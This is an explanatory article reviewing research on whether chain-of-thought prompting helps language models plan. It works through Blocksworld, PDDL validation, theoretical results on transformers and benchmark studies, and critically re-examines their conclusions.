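# Chain-of-thought prompting and long-horizon planning in language models

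## Planning problems, language models and written reasoning steps

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Classical planners are programs that read a formal description of a task and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text instead, and users can ask them for a plan in ordinary English. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. A long-horizon task is one that needs dozens or hundreds of actions.

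Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning steps make language models better planners or only make them look like planners. Results have changed with each generation of models. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, the best model they tested, produced valid plans for about 12% of tasks on average. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave newer models much harder tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of them than the best classical planner in the comparison. The newer models write long reasoning without being asked to, so the reasoning text and the improvement appeared together. This doesn't show that the text caused the improvement, and examining that question requires some definitions.

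### The parts of a planning task

A planning task consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions with fixed rules. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *ACPBench*, a set of test questions about planning, define each action *a* by three sets of facts: its preconditions pre(*a*), which must hold before anyone can take the action, its add effects add(*a*), which become true, and its delete effects del(*a*), which stop being true. An action is applicable in state *s* if *s* contains all of its preconditions. Taking it produces the next state:

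*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

In words: strike out the deleted facts, write in the added ones, and leave everything else alone.

A plan is a sequence of actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) calls a plan executable if every action is applicable in the state produced by the earlier actions. The plan is valid if the last state also satisfies the goal. Classical planning assumes that each action has exactly one outcome and that the planner knows the whole state, so a failure cannot be due to chance or missing information.

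### A worked example with three blocks

The standard example is Blocksworld, a table with some blocks on it and a hand that can hold one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux concede in *Blocks World* that it has little direct practical significance, but planning researchers have used it more than any other example since the 1960s. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it. There are four actions. An empty hand can *pick up* a clear block from the table or *unstack* it from another block. The hand can then *put down* the block on the table or *stack* it on another clear block.

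Suppose that C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough:

| Step | Action | Blocks afterwards | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | C on A; A and B on the table | empty |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A and B on the table | C |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table | empty |
| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table | B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table | empty |
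| 5 | Pick up A | B on C; C on the table | A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C; C on the table | empty |

The formula above generates every row. The preconditions of step 1 are that C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty. The action deletes those three facts and adds that the hand holds C and that A is clear. No shorter plan exists, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

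The goal has two parts, and a planner that completes one before starting the other has to undo the first, whichever it chooses. If it starts with A on B, it removes C and puts A on B, but B is then under A and can't be moved onto C. If it starts with B on C, it needs only two actions, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower of three. Undoing the first part lengthens the whole plan from six actions to at least ten. The six-action plan interleaves the two parts. It clears A in preparation for putting it on B, but puts B on C before moving A. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit the problem to Allen Brown. Planning researchers call it Sussman's anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who popularised it.

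### Applicability, reachability and landmarks

At the start of the example, the only applicable actions are unstacking C and picking up B. Picking up B first leads to a detour, but a planner can't detect this by checking preconditions one step at a time without also looking further ahead.

A fact is reachable if some sequence of actions makes it true. In the example, A can end up on B, but no sequence puts A on B and B on A at once. Kokel and colleagues note that deciding whether a fact is reachable is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method always runs in time polynomial in the size of the task description.

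Landmarks are facts that must be true at some point in every valid plan. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) points out that the initial facts and the goal facts are trivially landmarks. "A is clear" is a more useful one here, since A cannot move until C is off it. The widely used classical planner described in *The LAMA Planner* (2014) places one landmark before another if the second must hold at the same time as the first or later, and if achieving the second too early would mean undoing it. For the three blocks, this rule gives "A is clear", then "B on C", then "A on B", which is the order in the six-action plan. Such orderings are only advice, and the ten-action plans break them and still reach the goal.

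### Finding any plan and finding a shortest one

The example is small enough to search by hand. Helmert (2026), in *B3. State-Space Search*, a lecture at the University of Basel, lists all 13 arrangements of three blocks: six single towers, six with a tower of two beside a lone block, and one with every block on the table. To count the arrangements of *n* blocks in *k* towers, put the blocks in a line in any order, cut the line at *k* − 1 of its *n* − 1 gaps, and ignore the order in which the towers stand:

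(*n*! / *k*!) × C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

Here C(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to choose the gaps. Summing over *k* gives 73 arrangements for four blocks, 501 for five and 58,941,091 for ten. These counts exclude states in which the hand holds a block.

Blocksworld is easier than these numbers make it look. A planner that accepts any valid plan can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block and no search. Corrêa and colleagues often found this strategy in the reasoning that Gemini models wrote on Blocksworld tasks. A model can therefore produce a valid plan for many blocks by following one well-known rule.

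Gupta and Nau proved, however, that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks, not from interfering subgoals of the kind in Sussman's anomaly. A simple rule (move a block to its final place as soon as possible, otherwise move one to the table) solves that three-block example with the fewest possible moves. For an example of a deadlock, suppose *a* sits on *c* and *d* sits on *e*, and the goal is to have *a* on *e* and *d* on *c*. Neither block can go straight to its place, so one has to move to the table first. When many deadlocks overlap, moving the right block to the table can resolve several at once, and choosing the right blocks is the hard part. Success rates therefore need a note of whether the test accepted any valid plan or only a shortest one. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid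 plan, and they say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when only a shortest plan is acceptable.

### PDDL and the validator

Researchers write planning tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL the action of stacking one block on another looks like this:

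```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The lines with "not" are the delete effects. Because the rules are explicit, a program called a validator, usually VAL, can check a plan mechanically. It starts from the initial state, tests the preconditions of each action in turn, updates the state, and compares the final state with the goal. If a plan for the three blocks begins by picking up A, VAL stops at the first action and reports that A is not clear.

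Testing a model in English complicates checking, because researchers must translate the PDDL into sentences and then turn the model's answer back into formal actions before VAL can check it. The wording can also change the result on the same task. Valmeekam and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, with one worked example in the prompt, solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld tasks in English and 75 of 600 in PDDL. Planning a wedding or a holiday often has no formal description, and human judges then tend to give a plausible plan the benefit of the doubt. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that many early reports of planning by language models rest on such lenient judgments. In their view, the models had shown broad knowledge of which actions exist, but the evaluations had barely tested whether they could sequence actions that interfere with one another.

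### How a language model writes steps

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete. Nothing in this loop checks preconditions or keeps a separate record of where the blocks are. Under direct prompting, which asks for the answer with no intermediate steps, the network must produce the first action of the plan directly from the task description. If the model writes other text first, the network runs many more times before it reaches the plan, and each run can use the text produced by earlier runs, such as the position of every block after step 3.

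A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues named chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 and reported results on arithmetic and other short problems. In the original form, a person puts a few solved problems into the prompt with the reasoning written out, and the model continues in the same style. A simpler form adds only an instruction such as "let's think step by step". For planning, *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used examples that state the situation before each action, why the action is applicable, and the situation afterwards. The table of six actions above has roughly that form. Tree of Thoughts extends the idea by having a search program choose among several candidate steps.

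A reasoning model writes a long chain-of-thought without such a prompt because training has changed its network. Developers usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make the kinds of text that ended in correct answers more likely. The reward typically depends on the answer, so it does not directly require the steps to be sound or even relevant. Results for prompted models do not necessarily apply to reasoning models, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues left them out of their comparison of prompting methods.

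### Three claims about chain-of-thought

The dispute about CoT and planning often runs three claims together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim about chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting is that it raises accuracy. Researchers test this by giving a model the same tasks with and without intermediate steps and counting the valid plans.

A stronger claim is that CoT gives the model a general procedure. Someone who writes out how to build a tower of three lettered blocks expects the method to work for other letters and taller towers, since the steps follow the same rule. A fair test therefore uses out-of-distribution tasks, which differ from the examples in the prompt. Stechly and colleagues gave their models examples with towers of two and three blocks, then tested them on towers of up to twenty.

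The remaining claim is that the written steps produce the answer. Accuracy cannot test this, so researchers have to alter the steps, or train models on meaningless ones, and see whether the answer changes. Stechly and colleagues cite work that gives reason to doubt the claim. When the correct option in every example multiple-choice question was A, models leaned towards A on new questions, but their written reasoning did not reflect this.

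None of these claims implies the others. A model can gain accuracy on small towers by copying the pattern of the examples and still fail on taller ones. Extra text may help because it lets the network run more times, regardless of the text's content. And a model may follow its written steps closely to a wrong plan, in which case the steps produced the answer but reduced accuracy.

### Planning and execution

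Execution means carrying out steps already decided, and a model can fail at it even with a good plan. The rule of putting every block on the table and rebuilding leaves almost nothing to decide. But with fifty blocks, a model that follows it may have to write up to two hundred actions while keeping track of every block, and even a small chance of error at each step adds up over that length. If VAL rejects action 140, its report does not show whether the model chose badly or lost track of a block.

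Stechly and colleagues tried to use arithmetic to distinguish failure to learn a procedure from failure to execute it. They asked GPT-4-Turbo to simplify long nested expressions, and accuracy fell as the expressions grew, even with CoT. They then tested the 118 elementary calculations that can appear in such expressions individually, and all five models scored 100%. They concluded that the models had failed to learn the procedure from the examples and that execution was not at fault. This inference seems too quick, because a model that gets 3 + 5 right in isolation may still copy the wrong part of a long expression into its next line, which is also an execution error.

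A model that acts step by step and sees the result of each action may reach the goal by reacting to what it sees, without having worked out a plan. Kokel and colleagues warn against reading such a success as proof of planning. An experimenter can measure execution alone by giving the model the finished plan and asking only for the states that follow.

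## Which tasks chain-of-thought helps with

CoT began as a method for arithmetic, and most of the evidence that it raises accuracy still comes from mathematics and logic. Part of planning resembles arithmetic because it involves applying fixed rules, such as when working out where the blocks are after each action in a block-stacking problem. Choosing the action is a different kind of task, and there is much less evidence that CoT helps with it.

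### The first results, in 2022

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions in the prompt before each test question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the solution shows that 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the final answer. The examples in the comparison prompt had only answers. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with the answer-only prompt. The gains were larger on harder problems, and tiny or negative on problems that needed only one operation.

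Wei and colleagues tested what mattered in the written steps by replacing or moving them. Models scored about the same as with direct prompting when they wrote a row of dots as long as the necessary equation instead of the steps, or when they wrote the steps after the answer. Writing only an equation helped with problems of one or two steps, but not much with GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps. These results support the claim that the written steps produce the answer, at least for short arithmetic.

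Two of their other tests come closer to planning. In one, the models joined the last letters of the words in a name, after seeing examples with two-word names. With CoT, Google's largest PaLM model solved nearly all new two-word names and some with three or four words, where direct prompting failed. This was early evidence that a model can apply a procedure to inputs longer than its examples, though only up to twice as long. The other test turned requests to a robot into sequences of actions, such as finding an energy bar, picking it up, finding the user and putting it down. CoT improved PaLM's score there too, but a four-action plan like that requires almost no search.

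Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the worked examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed the text back with a second phrase to prompt the final answer. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. In the table, MultiArith is another set of multi-step word problems, and the PaLM scores come from Wei and colleagues.

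| Model | Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| text-davinci-002 | "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | Eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Examples, answers only | – | 17.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | Worked examples | – | 56.9% |

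On arithmetic, a one-sentence prompt with no examples did far better than eight examples without working. But on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, the sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some apparent gains outside arithmetic came from a poor baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that combine several facts, accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase for requesting the answer, but fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with another. Guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% probably reflects answers in the wrong form. The arithmetic gains were nearly the same with both phrases.

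### Why written steps can help in principle

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer processes every position in the text at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations the network can perform in sequence before it produces a token, and this limit does not increase for longer problems. Writing an intermediate result into the text allows more operations in sequence, because the next run of the network takes that result as input to its first layer.

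Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the mathematics of this idea and report that transformers with CoT are strictly more powerful than transformers without it. How much more depends on the number of written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, let *t*(*n*) be that number for an input of length *n*, and prove that

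TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*))

If a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve a problem in about *t*(*n*) steps, then some transformer can solve it with about *t*(*n*) written tokens.

If a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer that writes no intermediate steps cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. Writing a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little, but a number proportional to the input length is enough to simulate any such machine. Blocksworld with a fixed number of blocks is a finite-state machine whose symbols are the actions. So in principle, a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the plan is long enough to keep track of the blocks.

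If the number of chain-of-thought steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. These include finding a path through a network that the input lists in full. A PDDL file describes a planning task without listing its network of states, which can be exponentially larger than the file. Deciding whether the goal can be reached is PSPACE-hard, so under standard conjectures no transformer with a chain of polynomial length can do it for every planning task. Long reasoning traces give a model more steps to carry out a plan, but finding one can still be hard.

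Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a related theorem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. With *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, including combining a series of rearrangements of a few objects. A few layers were enough for this task with CoT, but without it the networks needed many layers or failed. The networks did not need written steps for modular addition, which they can do in parallel.

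These theorems prove that suitable network parameters exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive result also assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions. The small networks of Li and colleagues did learn their tasks, but from large amounts of synthetic data made for those tasks. GPT-4 has much less task-specific data to learn from when it is given only a few examples in its prompt.

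The theory does help explain the result with dots. A row of dots is the same whatever the network has computed, so it carries no intermediate result to the next run. The dots let the network do more computation in parallel, but they don't increase the number of operations it can do in sequence.

### A review of 110 papers

By 2024 many developers and researchers used CoT for almost any question. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined whether published results justified this. Of all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, 110 compared CoT with direct prompting on the same model and data. These papers reported 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. CoT added an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct prompting and 56.8% with CoT.

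They then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives averages over all 14 models when the prompts contained no examples. "Soft reasoning" covers problems in ordinary language that take several inferences, such as short murder mysteries.

| Type of question | Direct | CoT | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
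| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Most of the gain on knowledge questions also came from questions involving math. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, includes physics and business questions that need a calculation. Sprague and colleagues divided its questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. They highlight that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the gain from CoT, but that figure is near the top of a wide range. The share runs from 10% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62%.

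With chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, GPT-4o gained 4.2 points on MMLU. The tenth of the questions with an equals sign contributed 2.4 of those points and the rest contributed 1.8, so the gain was about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 on the others. However, the equals sign can be in the model's own working, so this split partly sorts questions by how the model answered them. It describes well where CoT helped, but a user couldn't use it to decide in advance when to ask for CoT.

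### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

CoT might improve performance on mathematics by helping the model set up the problem correctly or by helping it carry out the calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated these two possibilities by having models first write a formal version of each problem, such as a short Python program. They call this stage planning, although it involves no search for a sequence of actions. The model then either gave the answer at once or worked through its own program step by step. In another condition, a Python interpreter ran the program.

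On GSM8K-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, GPT-4o mini scored 12.3% with direct prompting. When it wrote a program and then answered immediately, it scored only 17.4%. When it worked through the program step by step, it scored 51.5%, about the same as with ordinary CoT (52.2%). Running the program in an interpreter raised the score to 70.4%. Setting up the problem correctly helped little unless the steps were then carried out, and the interpreter did this more reliably than the model.

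Sprague and colleagues conclude that CoT is a poor but universal substitute for symbolic solvers. This conclusion holds less well on some of their other datasets. On ordinary GSM8K, GPT-4o mini did slightly better with CoT (94.2%) than with the interpreter (90.5%). On FOLIO, a set of logic problems, CoT scored 70.4% and the solver 62.6%, because a quarter of the model's formal versions of the problems would not run. A solver needs a correct description of the problem, as does a classical planner that works from a PDDL file written by a language model.

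If CoT mainly helps with execution, then in Blocksworld it should help a model track the blocks more than it helps the model decide which block to move. Sprague and colleagues did not test this. They left long-horizon planning almost entirely out of their experiments, partly because there was already a large dispute about it, including Stechly and colleagues' work on CoT prompts for Blocksworld.

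### Eight kinds of question about planning

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, published a test of this distinction in July 2026. They used ACPBench-Hard, an open-ended version of the ACPBench questions of Kokel and colleagues. It has eight subtasks of 130 items each, 1,040 in all, and a program checks every answer against the PDDL description. Four subtasks concern what happens at a single step:

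- list the actions that are applicable now
- give the facts that change when someone takes an action
- find the first invalid step in a plan
- choose a next action that leads towards the goal

Three subtasks require considering more of the possible states: deciding which facts can ever become true, naming an action that can never become applicable, and naming a landmark. The remaining subtask is to remove unnecessary steps from a plan.

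Huang and colleagues tested freely downloadable models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They ran each model under three conditions. For direct prompting, they switched off the model's thinking mode, in which it writes a reasoning trace before answering, and gave examples with answers only. For CoT, they switched the mode on and gave examples with reasoning. In the scratchpad condition, the model also ran inside an agent program and kept files of the states it had visited, the states it still had to explore and the dead ends it had met. The difference between direct prompting and CoT therefore reflects both trained reasoning and worked examples, not a prompt alone.

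On 800 of the items, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 47.8% with direct prompting, 62.0% with CoT and 53.6% with the scratchpad. The extra files seem to have hindered the model. Seven of the eight models for which the scratchpad worked properly did no better with it than with CoT.

### A model of success that needs two abilities

Overall scores like these can hide different changes in different skills. To separate them, Huang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version, a test-taker with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

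*p* = σ(*θ* − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. The version that they settled on has two abilities and multiplies the probabilities:

*p* = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂)

Multiplying the two probabilities of success treats both abilities as necessary. Suppose a model's ability exceeds the difficulty by 3 on one dimension and falls short by 2 on the other. The separate probabilities are 0.95 and 0.12, and their product is 0.11. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the differences would add to 1 and the probability would be 0.73.

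The evidence for exactly two abilities is modest. A model that multiplies two abilities predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, against 84.7% for a single-ability model. A model in which two abilities could compensate for each other also predicted 84.7%, which favours the multiplied form. Huang and colleagues also cite two standard scores that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. The penalty in one, the Bayesian information criterion, grows with the sample size. The published values imply a sample size of nine, and with ten or more this criterion would favour a single ability.

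The difficulty estimates sort the subtasks sensibly along two dimensions, which Huang and colleagues call operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Questions about single steps were hard mainly on the first, and questions about reachability and landmarks were hard mainly on the second. Listing every applicable action was hard on both, and removing unnecessary steps was easy on both.

Scale and CoT affected operational reasoning and structural enumeration very differently. In a regression across all models and conditions, the coefficient for model size was 4.34 for operational reasoning and 0.07 for structural enumeration. Compared with direct prompting, CoT raised operational reasoning by 1.81 units and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39. These estimates come without error margins, so the small decrease is best read as no improvement. The pattern fits Sprague and colleagues' finding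 that written steps helped models apply rules and keep track of the results in mathematics.

It is uncertain how far this extends to larger models. Huang and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial systems, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved hard planning tasks at about the same rate as a classical planner. Both results can be right, because a model needs to find only one path to the goal to produce a valid plan, but it has to rule out every path to show that a fact can never become true. A model could therefore be poor at structural enumeration and still plan well on tasks with many solutions.

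### Instructions for models that already reason

Models once gave a bare answer unless a CoT instruction prompted them to write out a solution. That was already changing in 2024, when Sprague and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps for reasoning problems by default, so the researchers had to tell models to answer immediately to get a direct baseline. Reasoning models work through a problem with or without a CoT instruction, so the instruction can only steer their reasoning.

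With thinking mode on, Huang and colleagues compared a general CoT prompt with one that explicitly asked for reasoning about landmarks, reachability and the whole path to the goal. On the reachability and landmark questions, the specific prompt helped most of the Qwen models but lowered the scores of all three Gemma models. It raised accuracy by 7.2 points for the smaller Granite model and lowered it by 2.3 points for the larger one. This seemingly useful advice had no consistent effect, so the models' weakness on these questions was probably not caused by a failure to think of the right approach.

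### Information that the models held but did not use

A model may also give a wrong answer when its network contains the information for a right one. Huang and colleagues looked for this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models (the numbers that pass between layers). The probe predicted whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid, and they compared its predictions with the model's own.

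The probe was right 66% of the time on average and the models 50%. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, and in 18% both were wrong. The gap was widest for questions about the effects of an action, where the probe was right 88% of the time. For landmarks and for actions that can never become applicable, it was right only about 58% of the time. The hidden states thus held a good deal of information about single steps and much less about the structure of the whole task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the probe had learned from labelled answers. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model could have used it.

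In a further experiment, Huang and colleagues used a classical search program to work out which facts and actions were reachable, then supplied this missing information as a complete list in the prompt. For comparison, they had the model write its own program to explore the states, or review its failed attempts and try again. The scores are for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

| Subtask | CoT | Own program | List supplied | Review of failures |
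|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the first invalid step | 93.1% | 55.4% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Give the effects of an action | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| List the applicable actions | 39.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| Decide which facts are reachable | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Name a landmark | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Name an action that can never apply | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

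The complete list raised accuracy on reachable facts by 13 points, while a false list of the same length lowered it by about 23 points from the level with no list, so the model evidently relied on the lists. The programs the model wrote failed mostly because it translated the planning task into code incorrectly. On the 325 of 1,040 items where a program explored the states correctly, the model always gave the right answer.

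Huang and colleagues' table does not fully support their conclusion that structural enumeration improves only when something else does the enumerating. Supplying the list made no real difference to the landmark score and little difference to the score for actions that can never apply, so a missing list cannot be the whole problem on those tasks. Reviewing failed attempts, without a list, raised the landmark score by almost 12 points.

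## Teaching a model to stack blocks by example

Huang and colleagues gave a model facts it was missing about a task, but a prompt can also contain the solution method, written out in worked examples. In 2024 Stechly and colleagues tested how far models could apply such a method beyond the examples. Their result is the most direct challenge to the idea that CoT prompting teaches a model to plan. Blocksworld suits this test because one simple method, unstacking every block and rebuilding, solves every task with a plan at most twice as long as the shortest one.

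### Five prompts, from general to specific

Stechly and colleagues compared five CoT prompts. The most general fits any question, and the most specific fits only a tiny set of Blocksworld tasks:

- Zero-shot CoT adds "let's think step by step" and gives no examples.
- The progression proof fits any task written in PDDL. It explains what makes a plan valid, and its examples track the state through each action but don't explain how to choose the action.
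- The universal algorithm fits any Blocksworld task. Its examples take apart all the towers, then work out which block is the base of each goal tower and build upwards.
- The stacking prompt fits only "table-to-stack" tasks, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. Its examples have two and three blocks.
- The lexicographic prompt also requires the goal tower to be in alphabetical order, such as A on B on C.

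Stechly and colleagues wanted to measure the gap between the tasks on which a prompt's method should work and the tasks on which the prompt actually raises accuracy.

They first tested each prompt on the full range of tasks its method covers, and found meaningful gains only for the narrowest ranges. Because the tasks in that comparison differed along with the prompts, they also ran most of the prompts on the same 261 table-to-stack tasks, with towers of 3 to 20 blocks.

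### Results on the same 261 tasks

The table gives the share of tasks for which each model produced a valid plan. "Plans only" means that the examples contained no reasoning.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Various Blocksworld examples, plans only | 13.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
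| Progression proof | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Universal algorithm | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Table-to-stack examples, plans only | 18.0% | 15.7% | 8.8% |
| Stacking prompt | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8% with no examples to 59.3% with the stacking prompt. Table-to-stack examples without reasoning raised it only to 8.8%, so the written steps account for nearly all of the gain. Stechly and colleagues then asked whether a more general prompt would preserve the gain, and concluded that only the most specific prompt came close.

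The results don't support this. GPT-4 reached 51.3% with the universal algorithm, achieving 86% of the gain it got from the stacking prompt. Claude 3 Opus did better with the universal algorithm than with the stacking prompt. Averaged over the three models, the universal algorithm scored 41.8% and the stacking prompt 41.5%.

Their summary does fit the progression proof, which left GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus with lower scores than they had with no examples. The universal algorithm's success is also less impressive than it looks, because the second half of its method is nearly the same text as the stacking prompt, and the first half requires no actions when every block is already on the table. A better reading of the results is that examples helped when they included a rule for choosing the next action. Examples that only tracked the blocks did not help much, which suggests that tracking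 was not these models' main weakness.

### Taller towers

Accuracy fell steeply as the towers grew, regardless of the prompt. A tower of *n* blocks takes 2(*n* − 1) actions, so the tasks ran from 4 actions to 38, and a classical planner solved all of them.

GPT-4's overall score of 59.3% suggests that Stechly and colleagues are too pessimistic when they say that CoT does not generalise beyond "a handful of blocks". If each of the 18 heights had about the same number of tasks, three-block towers made up less than 6% of the test, and most of the score came from towers taller than any in the stacking examples. The prompt would then have worked well past the height of its examples before it failed.

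They also tried self-consistency, a method that samples several chains of thought and keeps the most common answer. With five samples per task and the stacking prompt, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy dropped from 40.6% to 24.5%, while Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly, from 24.5% to 26.4%. Voting works when correct attempts agree, but most tasks here produced five different plans, so the program had to pick one at random. A table-to-stack task has only one shortest plan, because the tower must be built from the bottom up, so at least four of the five different plans were invalid or contained unnecessary moves.

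### Coin flips, letters and arithmetic

To check that the problem was not peculiar to Blocksworld, Stechly and colleagues made longer versions of three tasks from earlier work on CoT. In the coin-flip task, the model reads who flipped a coin and who didn't, and says whether it is still heads up. The last-letter task went up to 20 words and the arithmetic task up to 29 operations. They added variants with similar inputs but different rules. These are the scores for GPT-4-Turbo:

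| Task | No examples | "Let's think step by step" | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 56.4% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| Join the last letters of the words | 10.0% | 52.5% | 51.1% |
| Join the last vowels | 5.8% | – | 27.0% |
| Join the first letter of the first word, the second of the second, and so on | 1.8% | – | 26.0% |
| Arithmetic | 24.1% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| Arithmetic, with a note that all intermediate results are single digits | 45.6% | 42.8% | 69.3% |

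The coin-flip method still worked on much longer problems. Accuracy was perfect for up to four people and didn't fall below 90% until there were 31. Stechly and colleagues give this result little weight because the task requires little more than counting. On the letter and arithmetic tasks, the advantage of CoT shrank quickly as the problems got longer, just as it had when the block towers got taller.

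One result supports their scepticism about what the examples convey. Models given worked examples with incorrect reasoning did almost as well as those given correct ones, scoring 96.8% on coin flips and about 48% on last letters. If the models had been learning the method from the examples, mistakes in the examples should have lowered their accuracy more.

The errors on the last-letter task are harder to interpret. On long lists, CoT answers contained the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues conclude that CoT had changed the style of the output without teaching a procedure. But a model that could find the last letter of each word, which is most of the procedure, would make the same errors if it lost track of its position in the list.

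An error on one of the variants looks more like a misunderstood rule. For the words "Analy Daniel", the correct answer is "aa", the first letter of "Analy" and the second of "Daniel". The model kept alternating between the two words for six letters and answered "aaaiye". It looked up five of the six letters correctly, so its main mistake was continuing past the second letter.

### Failing to learn a method and failing to carry it out

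Stechly and colleagues infer from these results that the models matched patterns in the examples and did not learn algorithms. They reason that someone who has learned a procedure can apply it to a longer problem, and the models could not. Their argument holds only if the model carries out the procedure without mistakes. A model that follows the right method and gets each action right 98% of the time will complete 92% of four-action plans but only 46% of 38-action plans. Falling accuracy alone could therefore reflect either pattern matching or occasional errors in following a learned procedure. Their check of 118 small calculations does not rule out errors in copying between steps.

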